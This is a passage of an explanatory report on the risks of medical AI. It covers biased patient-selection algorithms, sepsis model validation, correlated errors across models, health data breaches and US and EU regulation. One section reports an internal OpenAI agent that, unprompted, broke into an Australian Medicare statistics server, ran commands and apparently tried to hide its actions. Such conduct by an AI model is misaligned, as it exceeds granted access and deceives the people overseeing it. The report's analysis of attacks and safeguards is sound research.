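The first is the algorithm from the previous section that selected patients for extra care. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

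The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles to care, such as transport and work, and to discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

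A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests showed the same pattern, so the pattern did not depend only on which illnesses doctors had recorded.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably produce a smaller increase, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available in advance.

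The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each model predicted. The table shows the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
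| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, at the price of a somewhat worse forecast of cost.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

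Buying a competitor's product might not have helped, because the whole industry favoured predicting cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Products from separate companies can therefore make the same error even if they share no code.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

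Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

The two results differ mainly because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored scores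 generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In a study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A shared model can therefore do the most harm where patients are sickest, and a good result at one hospital is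 weak evidence that the model will work well at another.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site.

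| Health system | AUC, second version | Score threshold that finds 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Hospitals cannot simply copy each other's thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. These patients had become septic within an hour of arrival without a blood count, and the model cannot score patients reliably that early without one. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

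The improved version also spread slowly. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, almost three years after its release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call heavy reliance on one algorithm "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses models of hiring to show that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the judgements it replaces and there is no sudden failure.

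Suppose the doctors at two clinics each miss 12% of cancers, with independent errors, and both clinics switch to a shared model that misses 10%. A patient who visits only one clinic is better off, but for a patient who visits both, the chance that neither finds the cancer rises from 1.4% to 10%. If more than about 19% of patients get a second opinion, the switch increases the total number of missed cancers.

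Later work disputes how serious the problem is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that everyone could share an algorithm that combines many different ones. In its simulations, the combined algorithm did slightly better than separate algorithms, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

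Hospitals could average the results of several diagnostic models. This would help only if the models made different mistakes, and attackers could still fool the average, as Levy and colleagues did with lung CT models.

### Do different models fail the same people?

A person failed by one system can try another, so Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2022 that the worst outcome is to be failed by every available system. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for such failures in nine commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the mood of a text, comparing three at a time on 11 datasets. On one set of recordings, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed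 together on 12.9%. The other datasets showed the same tendency.

Improving one system did little to help the people whom all three systems had failed. These cases made up 27% of the errors that an improved system could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it fixed.

Toups and colleagues examined 656 photographs of skin lesions that two AI models and two dermatologists had classified as cancerous or harmless. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they were wrong together 1.5 points less often. The doctors' results did not differ significantly by skin tone. The comparison included only two models and two doctors, so it provides little evidence about dermatology products in general.

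Some cases are harder than others, so errors coincide even when readers share nothing. To reproduce the pattern in the commercial systems from differences in difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Under that assumption, two otherwise independent readers who each missed 10% of cancers would both miss about 3% of them, instead of 1%. The researchers consider these values quite extreme and suspect that shared data and components explain part of the pattern, but the companies disclose too little to test this.

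Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

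Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions were general rather than medical, and the models are now old. If the trend has continued, asking a second leading chatbot to check the first may provide less protection than it used to.

The similarity also affects tests in which one language model grades another, as in several of the medical studies described earlier. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It often overrated models from its own company the most.

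### Shared parts and shared updates

Two diagnostic products can come from different sellers but depend on the same data. Much of the chest X-ray research described earlier uses a few public collections, such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Two developers who train on the same collection start with the same labelling errors, and a hospital that tests both products on that collection will not discover them.

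Foundation models create a closer link between products. If two companies adapt the same model, any scan feature it fails to record is missing from both products. The most direct evidence of this kind of link comes from the attacks described earlier, in which a noise pattern or backdoor made for one medical foundation model also worked on others. No one knows how often ordinary diagnostic errors spread this way.

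An update to a shared model can introduce a fault at every clinic that uses it. Suppose 100 clinics use the same mammogram model, each screens 10,000 women a year, and an update lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Each clinic then misses about 12 cancers a year instead of six, an increase its staff could attribute to chance. Together, the clinics miss about 600 more cancers a year.

Counting flagged scans would not reveal the fault. A clinic would flag about 545 women a year instead of 551, and that number normally varies by about 23 from year to year.

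### Would separate doctors do better?

Doctors' errors are not independent either. In the dermatology test, the two doctors' errors overlapped even more than the two models' did. Doctors learn from similar textbooks and find many of the same cases difficult, and health systems can spread bad habits as effectively as software can.

A shared model is much easier to investigate and correct than the judgement of thousands of doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the care algorithm, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. When the researchers and the company changed the algorithm to predict a mix of health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The new version was not yet in use when the study came out.

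A good shared model can also reduce harm by making fewer mistakes. If doctors miss 20% of cases of a disease and the model misses 10%, most patients gain even if the model's errors are perfectly correlated. The argument is weaker if hospitals adopt a model without checking the maker's figures, as many did with sepsis tools. It is also weaker for groups whose disease the model often misses, since going to another hospital may not help them.

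### Silent trials, staged releases and different models

Before a model influences any care, a hospital can run it without showing clinicians the scores, then compare those scores with what happens to the patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, which scored patients in 198,494 encounters over about six months at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system.

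The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, but 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions. Most of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of those who went home had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. A hospital that looked only at the overall AUC would overestimate how well the model distinguishes ward patients with sepsis from those without it.

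Dutta and colleagues also checked results by sex, race and ethnicity and looked for changes from week to week. The AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and performance did not drift. If the model is good, though, patients go without its help until the silent trial ends.

After release, the vendor is better placed than any single clinic to spot a gap between groups. In the previous section's example, one clinic saw too few cancers in the smaller group to reveal the gap. A hundred such clinics would see about 900 of these cancers a year. The model would miss about 180 of them, compared with 90 if it worked as well as it does for other women, and that difference is far larger than chance could explain. For this to work, the clinics would have to record patients' groups in the same way and share their results. Each clinic would still need to check its own figures, because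 a combined total can hide a hospital where the model works badly, as Epic's results show.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. If the vendor in the earlier example sent its update to five clinics first, the fault would cause about 30 extra missed cancers in a year instead of 600. Those clinics would miss about 60 of their 300 cancers instead of 30, which is a clear warning. But clinics may not discover a missed cancer until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next scan, so each stage could take a year or more.

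A vendor can find many faults sooner by running the old and new versions on the same stored scans with known outcomes. It can also keep the old version running in the background after the switch, as the four health systems did with Epic's first sepsis model. Radiologists can then look at the scans for which the two versions give different results. Neither method would reveal an error that both versions make.

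Using different models in different hospitals limits how far one fault can spread, and using two in the same hospital gives patients a second reading. Both options require testing and maintaining more products, and the second also raises more false alarms. Models sold under different brand names may still make the same errors, so a hospital should measure the overlap before it pays for a second model. If two models are tested on 200 confirmed cancers and each misses 20, both will miss about two of the same cancers if their errors are independent. If they miss 11 of the same cancers, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the second model finds only nine of the 20 that the first one missed.

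## Have such attacks happened, and what do the rules require?

Biased and inaccurate models have already affected large numbers of patients, as the American care algorithm and the first Epic sepsis model show. But there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker manipulating a diagnostic model in clinical use, or of anyone other than researchers recovering patients' records from a medical model.

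Incident databases can list research as actual harm. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* classifies a membership inference study led by the Technical University of Munich as an incident in which harm had already occurred. But the researchers carried out the attacks themselves, using research datasets. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation.

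### How health data leaks now

Patient records often leak by ordinary routes. American healthcare organisations reported 650 large breaches last year, each affecting at least 500 people, according to the US Office for Civil Rights, as cited in the Taiwanese news report *報告揭醫療業 AI 資安缺口* (林, 2026).

The largest known case began in February 2024, when criminals used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims. The remote-access portal they used did not require a second proof of identity. They copied data on about 190 million people and locked the systems with ransomware, and the company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid them $22 million. Ransomware can also delay diagnoses. An attack in June 2024 disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a test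 result was one of the factors in a patient's death.

Neither group of criminals needed to attack a diagnostic model. Bortsova and colleagues reported 45 million scans stored on unprotected servers, where copying them would not even require a break-in. A thief who can copy a whole archive has little reason to reconstruct blurred images from a model trained on it.

AI tools are also starting to leak records by accident. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case in Ontario, Canada, in which an automated note-taker joined a meeting of hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

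Survey results differ on how common unapproved AI tools are. Bettelheim cites a survey in which 72% of 250 health security and AI officials said AI tools or agents were being deployed without the IT department's formal approval. 林 reports a survey of 105 healthcare organisations in which 30.8% had found staff using unapproved AI tools. The questions differed, and the security companies behind both surveys, Imprivata and Clearwater, profit from concern about the problem. In the second survey, only 14.3% of organisations could fully verify their outside suppliers' AI safeguards, so most would have to rely on a vendor's assurance that its diagnostic model was secure.

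### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026, an AI agent broke into a government health service. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and nobody had told it to break in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

The agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the site's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also appeared to try to hide what it had done, according to an analysis Bettelheim cites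 from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the website held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. The breach changed no diagnosis, and OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

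The delay in discovering the breach is more worrying. According to the documents, it happened on 19 June, although the prime minister had earlier said 18 July. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the message. Australian security agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves, and a government inquiry is examining why.

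### What would an attacker gain?

Fraud remains the most plausible motive for altering scans. Suppose the clinic owner from the earlier example screens 10,000 women a year, and his model normally flags about 551 of them, give or take 23. If he altered 20 healthy women's mammograms each year and made $1,500 from each resulting biopsy, he would gain $30,000 a year, and the extra flags would not stand out because they would be within the usual variation.

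An insurer could still catch the owner by pooling several years of results or asking a second laboratory to review the biopsies. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, the 2019 *Science* article examined the interests of the parties in health insurance and the checks between them, and argued that technical defences alone would not be enough. The same checks limit what the owner would gain by using AI, since he has no reason to fool a model if the insurer pays for a biopsy on a doctor's word.

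For extortion, locking a hospital's archive works better than secretly altering scans, because it gives the criminal immediate leverage without first having to convince the hospital that scans were altered. That could change if a criminal altered a few scans, proved it, and claimed to have altered hundreds more. A hospital without digital signatures on its images could not easily rule this out, and might have to recheck every recent scan.

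Cruder methods also suit a saboteur who wants to harm many patients, but forgery makes more sense when the target is one person. Mirsky and colleagues, who added tumours to lung scans, suggested that an attacker might use a false diagnosis to stop a political candidate.

An insurer's motive for finding out whose data trained a cancer model depends on the law. The Affordable Care Act bars American health insurers from charging individuals more because of their medical history, but life insurers can generally still take it into account.

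### Would anyone have noticed?

The lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, because hospitals cannot reliably recognise an attack. A miss caused by an attacker looks like an ordinary miss, and a membership test looks like an ordinary query. Such a test would also not show up in the American count of large breaches, which covers only those that affect at least 500 people.

If each attack independently has a probability d of leading to a confirmed public report, the chance of seeing no reports after N attacks is

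(1 − d)^N

The table shows how many attacks could take place while still leaving at least a 5% chance that the public would hear of none.

| Chance that an attack leads to a report | Attacks that could go unreported |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The last row shows only that a lack of reports could not rule out hundreds of attacks, not that they have happened.

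The lack of known cases is still some evidence against frequent attacks. Fraud schemes involve employees who may report them, and American prosecutors bring many healthcare fraud cases. If clinics were routinely altering scans to deceive AI systems, an insider would probably have exposed one by now. Rare attacks by one or two people would be much harder to discover.

### Security tests for less than a dollar

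Hospitals could learn more by testing their models, and a July 2026 study suggests that part of the work has become very cheap. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave AI agents a trained medical model, patient data and written instructions for an audit. The agents had to write and run their own code for four tests:

1. Alter the inputs with the one-step gradient attack, using a stand-in model, and measure how far the diagnostic AUC falls.
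2. Try to tell which patients were in the training data.
3. Check whether predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.
4. Move patients' values in small steps towards those of a patient with the opposite outcome, and count the steps until the prediction changes.

The agents combined the results into a security score from 0 to 100. Three language models each audited six medical models three times, for 54 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed 11. In one of its failures, GPT-4o measured everything correctly but miscalculated the score as about 35 instead of 57.

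The 54 runs cost about $47 in fees, or 87 cents each. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six models. Eniolade says a manual audit takes weeks, but did not time one.

The result does not show that a hospital could test an X-ray model for a dollar, because the agents received step-by-step descriptions of each attack and the medical models were small and took tables of numbers as input. Three used 30 measurements of breast cells, and the others used eight facts about intensive care patients. The audit also did not test for data poisoning or measure errors by patient group. For comparison, the 900 hours of computing for Knolle and colleagues' privacy audit would cost $2,700 at an assumed $3 an hour.

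The single score can also mislead. For the least protected breast cancer model, the four results, each on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.004, 0.991, 0.622 and 0.974, and the score was

100 × (0.35 × 0.004 + 0.25 × 0.991 + 0.20 × 0.622 + 0.20 × 0.974) ≈ 57

The first result means that the simplest attack cut the model's diagnostic AUC from above 0.99 to almost zero. The model still earned more than half the total marks because it did well on two of the other tests. Two models trained to resist the attack scored a perfect 1.0 on the first test. Eniolade acknowledges that these models may be robust, or that the stand-in may have failed to find a useful attack.

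Even with these limits, the study weakens the argument that basic testing is too expensive. A hospital would need access to the model, suitable patient data and someone able to judge the results. Vendors already have the model and the data, so it makes more sense for testing to start with them.

### What American rules require

Rules could make vendors run such tests, but the main American and European ones differ in what they cover and when they apply.

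| Rule | Status | Main failure it addresses | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US device law | In force since 2023 | Altered answers | Makers of connected devices |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Uneven errors, with advice on the other two | Makers |
| US rule on patient-care decision tools | Adopted in 2024 | Uneven errors | Hospitals and clinics that receive federal money |
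| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Does not yet apply to medical devices | Altered answers and leaked data | Makers |
| European Data Protection Board opinion | Adopted in December 2024 | Leaked data | Organisations that develop or use a model |

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers new applications for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale. It must also provide updates, list the device's software components, including open-source ones, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

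These duties address ordinary software flaws better than attacks on a model. A list of components can reveal a library with a known weakness, but it would not show that someone had mislabelled 250 of the training scans. Devices that the FDA authorised before the law took effect are also exempt until their makers submit a new application, such as one for a major change.

The cybersecurity section of the FDA's January 2025 draft also covers attacks on the model itself. But the agency's page for the draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), marks it as non-binding and "Not for implementation". The final version was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The FDA does not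 appear to have published a final version by early December.

In the draft, the FDA asks makers to check for uneven errors by reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, at each threshold the customer can choose, with the uncertainty of every figure. It also asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from different clinics, and whether the developers were denied access to the test data. Otherwise a test may not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, such as the presence of a ruler, which appears more often in photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

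The uncertainty figures could be the most useful part. Suppose a maker tests its mammogram model on 20 women from a small group, all of whom have cancer, and the model detects 16 of the cases. The sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to show whether the model is worse for this group than average or slightly better.

It is less clear how much of this is already compulsory. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said makers are required to train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and "should" also validate the algorithms in those patients. The draft is not binding, but FDA reviewers can ask for such evidence when they assess a product.

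In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a separate rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits hospitals and other healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. From May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

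The rule's focus on inputs leaves a gap because a tool can be biased without using race as an input, as the care algorithm was. Models can also infer a patient's race from an X-ray alone. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools, but a hospital could search its software for race variables, find none and overlook a large difference between groups in how often disease is missed. The rule also does not require the maker to supply any evidence, so a hospital may have to require subgroup results in its purchase contract or measure them itself.

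Neither the rule nor section 524B limits how much a model may reveal about its training data. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, restricts what hospitals and their contractors do with identifiable records, but it generally stops applying once a hospital removes identifying details in an approved way. A developer can therefore train a model on such records and publish the model without measuring whether an attacker could tell who was in them.

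### What European rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names the attacks most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 10 also requires makers to examine training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Makers must document how they meet these requirements and state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

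The EU AI Act generally treats a diagnostic model as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. As passed in 2024, the Act applies its duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028, and in December it proposed changing device law to exempt medical devices from most of the duties. Under either date, makers of diagnostic models do not have to comply with Article 15 yet.

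Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. It does not mention adversarial examples or data poisoning. Even Article 15 sets no pass mark, such as the share of attacks a model must resist, and leaves the details to technical standards. Levy and colleagues' results on adapted attacks suggest that a maker could satisfy a weak standard by testing against an old attack.

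For leaked data, the question in Europe is whether a trained model itself contains personal data. If it does, the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, applies to anyone who stores or shares the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must make it very unlikely that anyone could extract individuals' training data from its parameters or obtain it through queries, taking into account all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use.

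The developer must be able to demonstrate this. The opinion lists evidence that regulators may examine, including tests against membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. Knolle and colleagues found that a good average result can hide a few highly exposed patients, so it may not be enough for a medical model. The opinion leaves each case to national regulators and does not analyse the GDPR's special rules for health data, so a hospital cannot know in advance how its regulator would classify a model.

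### What general chatbots escape

Most of these requirements can fail to apply to a chatbot that explains a patient's lab results, because American and European device law depends mainly on a product's intended use. A company needs authorisation to sell a program for detecting cancer on mammograms, but usually not to sell a general assistant, even if a patient uploads a mammogram to it. In that case, the company does not have to give a device regulator data on the assistant's sensitivity, its errors by patient group or its resistance to hidden instructions.

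American law also exempts some software written for professionals. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. That condition is hard to apply to a language model, which can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

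The American discrimination rule still covers a hospital whose doctors use a chatbot to help with decisions about patients, though not a patient who uses one at home. HIPAA generally does not protect records that patients upload to a chatbot themselves. In Europe, the data protection opinion applies to general language models as well as medical ones. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to carry out adversarial testing, but this testing concerns large-scale risks and does not have to include missed diagnoses.

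The FDA has started to consider rules for generative AI products that companies intend for medical use. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests assessing them somewhat like doctors in training, first with standard tests and then with confirmation in clinical use. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. Taylor reports that draft guidance on the subject is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* also mentions a senator's draft legislation that would give the agency new powers over AI.

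Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.
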